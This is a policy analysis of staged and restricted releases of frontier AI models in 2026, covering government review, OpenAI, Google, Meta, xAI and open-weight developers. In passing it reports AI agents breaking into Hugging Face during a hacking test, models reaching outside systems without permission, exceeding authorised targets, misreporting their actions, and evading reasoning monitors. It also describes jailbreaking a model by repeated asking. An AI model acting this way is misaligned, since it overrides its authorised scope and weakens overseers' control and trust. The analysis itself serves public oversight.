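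The centre's budget is small for this job. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the search would have cost about $1.4 million, or a seventh of the centre's annual budget. Developers can lend the centre computing power, as Anthropic has promised to do for joint research, but this makes the centre reliant on the companies it tests.

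Its leadership has been unstable. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has filled in. Other staff have left.

The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations of models. De Mooy relays a report that, within days of the June order, the administration told it to stop. In August members of Congress asked why. As a result, outsiders can't check the administration's claims about particular models. Officials have defended the order against Anthropic by citing a government evaluation that the public has never seen.

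In October The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Those two offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

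Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others think it will gain influence and perhaps money by being closer to the president. Both may well be right. The change would probably have helped in June, when one part of the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards and another shut the model down days later. But when the people who measure a model's risks report to the people who negotiate its release, outsiders have less reason to trust the findings, especially if they never see the results.

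CAISI is weak, but the framework as a whole may not be, since the NSA is a large agency with its own cyber experts. However, the NSA's work will be classified. If CAISI's work stays private too, the public can't judge the quality of any review.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that is to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

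So far its known work has had little to do with the timing of releases. The first meeting, in late October, was about how existing liability law could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December members of the group met the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the resulting deadlines, which include hiring an external auditor by 31 December and having minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of the listed deadlines concerns limited previews or trusted partners.

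The Force could still affect releases indirectly. It might put the agencies that contradicted one another in June under one coordinator. It also leans towards national security, with an intelligence chief leading it and the Pentagon's chief technology officer as a member. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that these appointments frame model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. If he is right, the government is now less likely to publish the framework.

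### What secrecy and weak testing do to a norm

On Bicchieri's account, a norm requires shared knowledge and expectations, and secrecy interferes with both. Developers who weren't at the August meetings can't know the rule, and even those who were can't easily tell whether a competitor submitted its latest model for review. Journalists and customers can't criticise a company for skipping a review if they don't know that one was due.

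The effect is probably smaller than it sounds for the leading companies. About half a dozen developers have reviewed the same text with the same officials, and some edited it together, so they know roughly what everyone has agreed to. A norm among so few companies may not need a public rulebook. A new company is much less likely to learn of the norm, and its model could cross a threshold the company has never seen.

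There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. Developers could use a published benchmark to train a model that scores just below the threshold, and attackers might learn from it which skills the government considers most dangerous. De Mooy answers that the government has handled the same problem in export controls for decades by publishing simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, and classifying how it assesses the technology. Computing power is the obvious equivalent for AI, but she considers it only a rough screen, because developers can add dangerous capabilities after the main run with training that uses little computing power. She would pair it with tests of what the model can do. A company could then at least predict whether officials will want to see its model.

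Weak testing would do a different kind of damage by giving developers good reason to abandon the practice once officials stopped insisting on it. Suppose the government's testers can handle one model at a time and need 30 days for each, and three developers finish models in the same week (the numbers are invented). Either the third developer waits 90 days before its partners get access, or the testers rush. Companies come to see slow reviews as a burden on whoever is unlucky in the queue, and they go through superficial reviews for appearances and learn nothing from them.

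Regular and competent review could remove much of the reason to defect, because no developer of a covered model would lose its place to a competitor by waiting if all of them faced the same wait. Companies can also plan launches around a fixed period much more easily than around a phone call from the Commerce Secretary. Under the order, a group of trusted partners is expected to get a covered model before the public does, so each review that follows it would produce a limited preview. De Mooy suggests that developers could also advertise that a model had completed the security review, which would give them a further incentive to take part. Customers might then start asking for the review, and a developer that skipped it would lose business regardless of how the government reacted. For that to work, the government would have to confirm publicly which models had passed.

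A later president could rescind the framework even if it is well run. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was signed. Previews might survive if customers and competitors had come to expect them by then, but they are unlikely to expect reviews that aren't made public.

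## OpenAI's Astra models and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June because the US government asked it to. By September it had a reason under its own safety rules to restrict a model. GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September 2026, was the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI gave the model to chosen organisations first and promised it to paying customers within days. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, to paying customers on the first day.

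### What the framework requires

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High, the level below Critical. The Critical level is for models that can attack many well-protected systems without human help. Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that it judges sufficient to minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development because, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, it could take harmful, unauthorised actions while still inside the company, even without a malicious user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation about Astra's safeguards, and the company's leaders decided that they were sufficient for a public launch.

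Neither level requires OpenAI to hold a limited preview. If its leaders think the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI can release a Critical model to everyone at once. This is close to Stein-Perlman's view that a developer does not need staging if its other precautions work, except that here the developer judges its own precautions.

### The delay before release

In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to secure its training systems. An OpenAI representative told Fortune (2026) that the pause had delayed Astra's release by some weeks.

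On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It therefore stopped any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and said that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, mainly because of tests in which its staff supervised Astra but gave it no technical advice. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so the staff asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

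The security company Irregular got less clear results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited those failures to avoid the Critical rating. It chose the stricter reading even though this meant more work before launch, which is some evidence that it takes the framework seriously.

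OpenAI released Astra to its first customers 27 days after the August warning. In the meantime, it used automated searches to find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met their severity criteria. In one OpenAI test built from jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

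OpenAI also staged Astra's release inside the company. It allowed only some internal uses at first, and Astra had to pass alignment tests before more employees could use it as a coding agent. The system card says this experience shaped the public safeguards, including a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In this case, a period of limited use did improve the public release, but the early users were OpenAI's own staff.

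### Who could use GPT-6 Astra

The first outside users were selected organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that ChatGPT subscribers and software developers would get the model "in the coming days". OpenAI didn't commit to a date for general availability, and it isn't clear exactly when the last of these customers got access. If OpenAI kept to that timeframe, the restricted stage was probably shorter than the 13 days for GPT-5.6, and much shorter than the 27-day wait before it.

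Even this short wait annoyed people. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Altman apologised for the staggered rollout and promised broader access soon. Wide release was still the norm in September by Finnemore and Sikkink's measure, which looks at who feels obliged to explain themselves.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the launch to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and reported that businesses were getting access first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. The resemblance is limited. Anthropic's partners had nine weeks with a model that didn't block their requests. According to the system card, OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations with full cyber safeguards in place, so most of those organisations had a few days with a model that refused to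 write exploits.

OpenAI restricted the less guarded version more tightly, giving it to a small group of "alpha testers". According to Fortune, the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI planned to add more defenders once it was confident that the model was useful to them without creating too much risk of misuse.

The public version can still do a lot of defensive work. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists secure code review among the tasks the model allows and exploit creation among those it blocks. In OpenAI's tests, the public version completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, and 7.4% of requests to run a simulated attack. For approved defenders, the figures were 92% and 76.9%. Defenders often need such exploits to decide which flaws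 to fix first, so the difference matters to those outside the programme.

No public statement suggests that officials asked OpenAI to stage this release, so it is better evidence of a voluntary practice than the GPT-5.6 preview, when OpenAI objected to the government's role in deciding who got access. But the government had finished its review framework a month earlier, and Astra's alpha testers resemble the officials and trusted partners who get early access under the executive order. OpenAI attributed the restrictions to its own framework, but the government's framework may also have influenced them.

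### Daybreak's two tiers

OpenAI had reorganised Daybreak on 10 August, three days after its warning about Astra. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers, both open to approved individuals and organisations:

- Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer safeguards, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches.
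- Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for cybersecurity, for people whose authorised work includes writing exploits or attacking systems to test them.

OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors what they do and makes them attest that their work is legal. From September it also required individual members to log in with hardware security keys.

The tiers differ greatly in practice. OpenAI wrote a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them in its public version and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

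Daybreak is therefore a form of tiered access. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) repeats OpenAI's claim that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. It also repeats a complaint, first reported by TechCrunch, that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave defenders worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is strongest where open-weight models are nearly as capable as OpenAI's, because attackers gain less from unrestricted models that are far behind.

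### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model rated Critical, to some Daybreak Red customers. NDTV reported that all approved customers in that tier would get it over the coming weeks. OpenAI therefore staged the rollout within its most restricted tier. On the same day it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer, 87 days after announcing it. If it treats GPT-6 Cyber the same way, most of the vetted security researchers will be about one generation behind a small favoured group.

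OpenAI published several results with the launch:

| Target | What OpenAI reported | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 81 previously unknown flaws of high severity | Mozilla assigned the severity rating and began releasing fixes, by OpenAI's account |
| Linux kernel | Working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown | OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches |
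| Software for power-grid equipment | Two previously unknown flaws | The security company Dragos ran the tests in a mock power plant |

Mozilla's rating is the best check on these numbers. Its engineers had to look at each report, and they had no reason to exaggerate how insecure their own browser was. But OpenAI made the rating public, and Mozilla was also using the model. Dragos was an OpenAI partner as well. A false claim is unlikely because these organisations could have contradicted it, but neither was disinterested.

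The Linux figures are harder to assess. A working exploit is better evidence than a suspected flaw because someone can run it to check, but OpenAI ran those tests itself. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced only 166 exploits with the same testing system. The Vanguard USA cites CyberScoop as reporting that the owners had patched everything, but ETV Bharat reports that some fixes were still in progress. ETV Bharat's account is more believable because open-source maintainers were slow to patch the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

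TechCrunch reported that the Linux project cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per exploit. Many criminal groups could afford that, which is a good reason to vet the users of such a model.

The early testing also led to at least one change. OpenAI said it refined GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards after the Dragos tests, but didn't say what was wrong with the safeguards. It also reported that the model stayed within its authorised targets in 99.93% of tests, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The earlier model, which OpenAI had already given to some customers, went outside its authorised targets in about one test in 18.

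### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. According to Bloomberg (2026), OpenAI said it did so because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems after test versions of its models reached outside systems without permission. It resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

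OpenAI could have given GPT-6.1 Astra to trusted partners, but vetting users helps prevent deliberate misuse and does little about a model that exceeds its instructions. Such a model can delete the wrong files at an honest bank as easily as anywhere else. A small preview would have limited the number of accidents and might have uncovered more kinds of failure. But OpenAI already knew about the main problem from its own tests, and had more reason to fix it than to study it on customers.

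GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November and was available the same day through the API and to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI therefore released the standard version without an initial restricted stage.

OpenAI restricted the version with fewer cyber refusals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's plan to offer it at launch only to the smaller group approved for Daybreak Red. This was stricter than the plan for GPT-6 Astra, which was to go to Daybreak Blue after the alpha testers.

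The case for releasing the standard version at once was mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that it rated High in AI self-improvement, its category for models that could speed up AI development. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted its refusals to compensate. In some tests, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These would have been good reasons to stage the release for a developer that did so whenever it was unsure of its safeguards.

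On the other hand, GPT-6.2 Astra added only moderately to the hacking ability that was already public. Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute got more dramatic results with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts and a typical run cost $168. But GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so the big jump had come with GPT-6 Astra in September.

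The institute published this result two weeks after the public launch. It had tested the models without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks. OpenAI says in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that the institute had an early version and that the released model has stricter protections. Ordinary customers therefore couldn't repeat the test unless they found a jailbreak.

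It is not publicly known whether the US government reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra, since US officials don't publish which models they have reviewed. The British institute and Irregular both tested its cyber capabilities, but their tests don't show whether US officials reviewed it too. If US officials did review it, they either raised no objection to an immediate public launch or raised one privately and settled it before the launch.

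### Rule, capability or circumstance

| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | First outside users of the standard version | Further wait for ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | About 20 customers, after a government request | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Selected Daybreak organisations | Days, according to OpenAI's plan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Paying customers | None |

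OpenAI doesn't follow a fixed rule when deciding whether to stage a release. It treated two Critical models differently, and the model rated below Critical had a documented wait of almost two weeks. The framework made OpenAI strengthen its safeguards before releasing GPT-6 Astra and probably lengthened the delay, but it didn't determine who would get the model first.

The models' capabilities are a better explanation. GPT-6 Astra was a large advance over anything OpenAI had released, and GPT-6.2 Astra was a smaller one, so OpenAI may have seen little point in staging the second release. That would be a sensible policy, but small advances add up, which was also the weakness in OpenAI's argument for releasing the full GPT-2.

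Circumstances also differed. GPT-6 Astra came out weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had strong reason to appear careful. By November, Mynavi News notes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google was selling a strong model at a lower price. OpenAI had also already lost nearly two months by shelving GPT-6.1. With only two voluntary decisions to compare, nobody outside the company can say how much each factor mattered.

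OpenAI is much more consistent about restricting access to the versions with fewer safeguards. It has vetted everyone who gets them, and it gave the GPT-6 ones to small groups first. Anthropic had moved to a similar arrangement by October. OpenAI now seems most likely to hold a limited preview before releasing a model to ordinary customers when the model is far more capable than the last one, when there has been a serious incident recently, or when officials ask for a preview.

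## Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic and OpenAI began the staged rollouts of 2026, and Google joined them that autumn. On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave it first to vetted cybersecurity specialists and a few other testers. Paying customers got it 13 days later. At the end of October Google released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in much the same way, but then released a third model, Gemini 4 Neon, to paying customers on the first day.

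The evidence on Meta and xAI is much thinner. Meta delayed a model, which is different from releasing it in stages. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored so far below the leading models that it may not have needed a preview.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, presented the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) as one for coding, office work and cyber defence. He wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before widening access. It gave no date for the next step.

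The security specialists came from the Fairwind Program, Google's access scheme for defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners can give access only to their own security teams, must track how those employees use it, and can't share or resell it. Partners can simulate attacks with authorisation, reverse-engineer software and analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research.

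CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* also names Deloitte, LexisNexis, Ambience Healthcare and Isomorphic Labs among the early testers. LexisNexis, a legal-research company, has little use for a head start in patching software, so Google was presumably also checking how the model handled ordinary professional work.

Google took part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access. There is no public sign that officials asked for the restriction, although they had asked for one on GPT-5.6. But Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google would widen access only after it had finished testing with US agencies and a small group of partners. If that is right, officials could have delayed the public launch by taking longer over their tests, without requesting a preview.

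The GPT-5.6 preview also lasted thirteen days, which gives defenders very little time to repair anything. Google's most striking example of how Argon could help them was the discovery of a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw could have exposed sensitive personal information, and Google said earlier frontier models had missed it. But Google reported the discovery when it announced the model, so testers must have made it before the preview began.

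It is harder to tell whether the preview improved the model. Google promised to use feedback, but that is not evidence that it found and fixed any weakness before 13 October.

On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and subscribers to its Pro and Ultra plans. It also said it would admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders a version without the cyber guardrails. Fairwind continued as tiered access after the preview ended, much like OpenAI's Daybreak.

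Google had commercial reasons to launch sooner. It had cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised for June, and Demis Hassabis had stepped aside as head of its AI lab. Another two weeks without sales was a small cost, because Google published Argon's benchmark results on the first day and got the publicity immediately.

A shortage of computing capacity doesn't explain the wait very well. Google launched Argon at half price until 30 November, and a company short of capacity would have little reason to offer a discount.

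### Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon

Google announced Carbon on 28 October, 15 days after Argon's general release. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model* quotes Pichai's post on X: "As we did with Argon, we're going to roll it out gradually + responsibly." He told everyone else to "hang tight". Altman had apologised for a similar wait in September, but Pichai presented gradual release as something Google now did, which is a small sign that the practice is becoming routine, at least at Google.

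Google gave Carbon to a select group of defenders that week. It planned to gradually add others from Fairwind's 650 partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. UA.News' *Google opens access to Gemini 4 Carbon and unveils agent swarm feature*, which relays a report by The Verge, says Google opened the model to paying developers, businesses and Ultra subscribers after two weeks.

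Google reported that Carbon did better on cybersecurity tasks than the rival models it was compared with. Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. Its lead was narrower at finding flaws (88.2% to 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro) and at patching them (71% to 68% on CWE-bench). Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* notes that Google ran these tests without guardrails, so the scores are a poor guide to how much the public version could help an attacker.

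The case for staging Argon was weaker on this evidence, because Argon only tied with Astra at patching, and OpenAI had begun selling Astra in September. Argon probably added only modestly to the hacking ability already available. A better reason for staging it was that the public hadn't yet tried to break Google's safeguards.

Neon had no such preview. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* announced that paying developers, businesses and subscribers would start getting the standard version the same day. Only the cyber version was restricted, and Fairwind's defenders were to get it "in the coming days". The defenders therefore had no head start, since ordinary customers got the standard version first.

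Neon wasn't obviously less dangerous than Carbon. Its cyber version scored 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro, and Google said it performed at the frontier on ExploitGym with half as many tokens as Carbon. Using fewer tokens makes it cheaper for an attacker to run a model against thousands of targets. But Google also said Neon's safeguards against misuse were comparable to Carbon's, and it was apparently satisfied with them. Anthropic and OpenAI had similarly released the standard versions of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra to the public without a delay.

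| Release | First access | First group | Days to general availability | Google's stated reason | US government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | Fairwind defenders and other early testers | 13 | Capabilities at this level need a phased approach | Voluntary access before release; request for a preview not found |
| Carbon | Week of 28 October | A select group of defenders | About 14 | To keep evaluating safeguards and gather feedback | Voluntary testing before release; request for a preview not found |
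| Neon, standard version | Launch day, after Carbon | Paying customers | 0 | No preview; safeguards comparable to Carbon's | Not found |

Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* is the source for the government's role in Carbon's release.

### Google's safety framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It sets capability levels for several kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and harmful manipulation, and covers the accompanying security and deployment measures.

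Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's 217-page safety report on the model. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the first critical level for cyberattacks, at which a model could significantly help people attempting high-impact attacks. Google reached the same conclusion about information that could help someone cause severe biological harm.

Google's smaller models had raised much less concern. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that its predecessor, 3.7 Flash, reached none of the framework's levels, and that 3.8 Flash added no meaningful new capabilities. Argon was a jump by comparison, and under Stein-Perlman's argument, developers would stage rollouts only for jumps of that kind.

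Google's first cyber level seems closer to OpenAI's High rating than to Critical. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but Google may have staged Argon's rollout at a lower level of concern than OpenAI had reached with Astra.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists trusted access among the company's mitigations, along with training, monitoring and restrictions on what the model can do. Google gave Neon strong safeguards because of the model's frontier-level capabilities, then released it to paying customers at once. This suggests that Google doesn't think it has to hold a preview every time a model comes near these levels.

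Mowshowitz thought the three major developers had made reasonable practical decisions so far, but complained that "no one is willing to commit to anything". The lack of commitment is a problem for a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because OpenAI can't count on Google to stage its next model if Google's managers can skip the preview whenever they are satisfied with their safeguards, and Google can't count on OpenAI either.

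### Meta's delay

ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

The delay showed restraint, but a delay alone isn't a staged rollout. It gives professional testers more time, which may be more useful than a preview, as the testing of GPT-5.6's safeguards suggested.

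Purely commercial limits on a launch, which Google has used, don't count as staging either, because a higher price doesn't screen out criminals. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on 13 October both Pro and Ultra subscribers got Argon in the Gemini app, but only subscribers to the more expensive Ultra plan got it in Antigravity, Google's coding tool.

### Whether Meta and xAI needed to stage

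The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of general ability, gives a rough idea of where the developers stood in late October. Hindustan Times gives these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Meta's Muse Wonder Full | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 34 |

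On these numbers, xAI wasn't a frontier developer in October, and Meta was a borderline case. This affects the first test of a norm, which is whether most frontier developers follow the practice. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each staged at least one release in 2026. They make up all of the frontier developers if Meta is excluded, and three of the four if it is included.

But the index score of 50 measures general ability, and developers staged their releases because of hacking ability. It would be better to compare Muse Wonder Full's hacking ability with that of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6. If it can attack a network as well as they could, Meta has a model of the kind that Anthropic and the US government thought dangerous enough to restrict a few months earlier.

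By autumn, however, the public could already use Fable 5.1 and Astra with their safeguards on. Releasing a weaker model gives attackers little they don't already have, provided its safeguards are about as good. If its safeguards are much worse, the weaker model could be more useful to a criminal than Carbon, because it would answer requests that Carbon refuses. Being behind the frontier therefore justifies skipping a staged rollout only if the model's safeguards are also comparable.

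xAI has disclosed something about its own view of these risks. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports third-party tests that put the model's ability to carry out a complete cyberattack below that of a human professional. That was over a year before Grok 4.7, so it says little about xAI's current models. Like the other major US developers, xAI also had a testing agreement with the US government.

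The index scores and the testing agreement don't show how xAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, or who first got access to Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, so it is too early to call either company a defector from staged rollout.

The Grok 4 model card also raises a general difficulty for staged rollout. xAI was most concerned about biology, where it found that Grok 4 significantly outperformed human experts. It still judged the overall risk of malicious use to be low because of existing international controls on the spread of weapons, and it relied on safety training and standing instructions to the model.

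Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all justified restrictions in 2026 at least partly by the need to help people who repair software. If a model's main danger is biological, its developer can still use a preview to test safeguards, but the preview would not give defenders a comparable head start, because nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen in two weeks. The developer would need safeguards that already work, or would have to keep the dangerous capability from the public for much longer.

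## Developers that publish model weights

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept their leading 2026 models on servers they controlled, so they could stop a rollout at any step or switch a model off, as Anthropic did in June. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that classifiers, monitoring and bans all require control over access. AISI adds that refusal training survives publication because it is part of the weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

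AISI's testers didn't need to do that with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

A recall would also fail in practice. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. Many of those downloads were probably automated, but anyone with a surviving copy could distribute the model again.

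### Staging before publication

An open-weight developer can still stage every step before it publishes the weights, and can then decide not to publish them. Chinese developers sometimes withhold weights. For example, Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. It had trained the model to find software flaws, but wrote in the model card that cyber capability had developed faster than it expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, up from 24.4% for the previous version. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence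 tests* that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

Z.ai mainly staged how people could use the model, and only partly who could use it. Ordinary customers could use the hosted model throughout the delay, with subscriptions from $18 a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments.

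It isn't clear how much of the safety work remained effective after Z.ai published the weights. Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect the copy that Z.ai hosts, but people who download the weights can run the model without these safeguards. Reserving functions for verified users also does little once anyone can download the model, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used it.

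Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still withholding those of the larger model. The jyn.dev blog post *a year to fix security* claims that almost anyone with some savings can run Flash and that it can carry out attacks with negligible human involvement. If that is even roughly right, delaying the larger model's weights by two weeks provided very little protection.

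Z.ai published the larger model's weights about two weeks after launch, as promised. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the licence requires some companies that host the model for others to undergo a security review by Z.ai if their revenue passes a threshold. This lets Z.ai keep a little control, since a model this size needs expensive hardware and many legitimate users will rent it from a host, but criminals can ignore the licence.

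Moonshot, another Chinese developer, also announced its Kimi K3 model before releasing the weights, which were due at the end of July. If Wagner is right, Moonshot didn't publicly give safety as the reason for waiting. US and British government testers jointly evaluated K3 that month, and it did much worse on ExploitBench than the best closed models. K3 didn't run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off.

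### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral offered Mistral Large 4 through its API as a preview on 6 October. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave 27 October as the date for the public release. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the weights came out on 29 October, 23 days after the preview began. Mistral had promised to publish them by the end of the month.

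Some of Mistral's steps in between were clearly meant for safety. It planned to give security experts and government authorities a version with fewer restrictions. That is the right version to test before an open release, because attackers can remove the restrictions once the weights are public. Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted the safeguards accordingly. It also gave a specialised variant to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense.

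Mistral's API preview looks more like ordinary product testing. Customers used a hosted model under Mistral's supervision, which reveals bugs and popular uses but gives little evidence of what people will do with a private copy. Mistral had also promised a publication date before testing finished. It reported that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, so about one in 29 gets through before anyone tampers with the weights.

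A developer can respond to a bad test result on a hosted model by adding a classifier or cutting off a group of users, but if it is about to publish the model's weights, it has to retrain the model, remove the capability or cancel publication. Neither Mistral nor Z.ai publicly named a result that would have made it cancel. Unless a developer names one, the early period can improve the model's refusals and give defenders some notice, but it isn't much of a check on the decision to publish.

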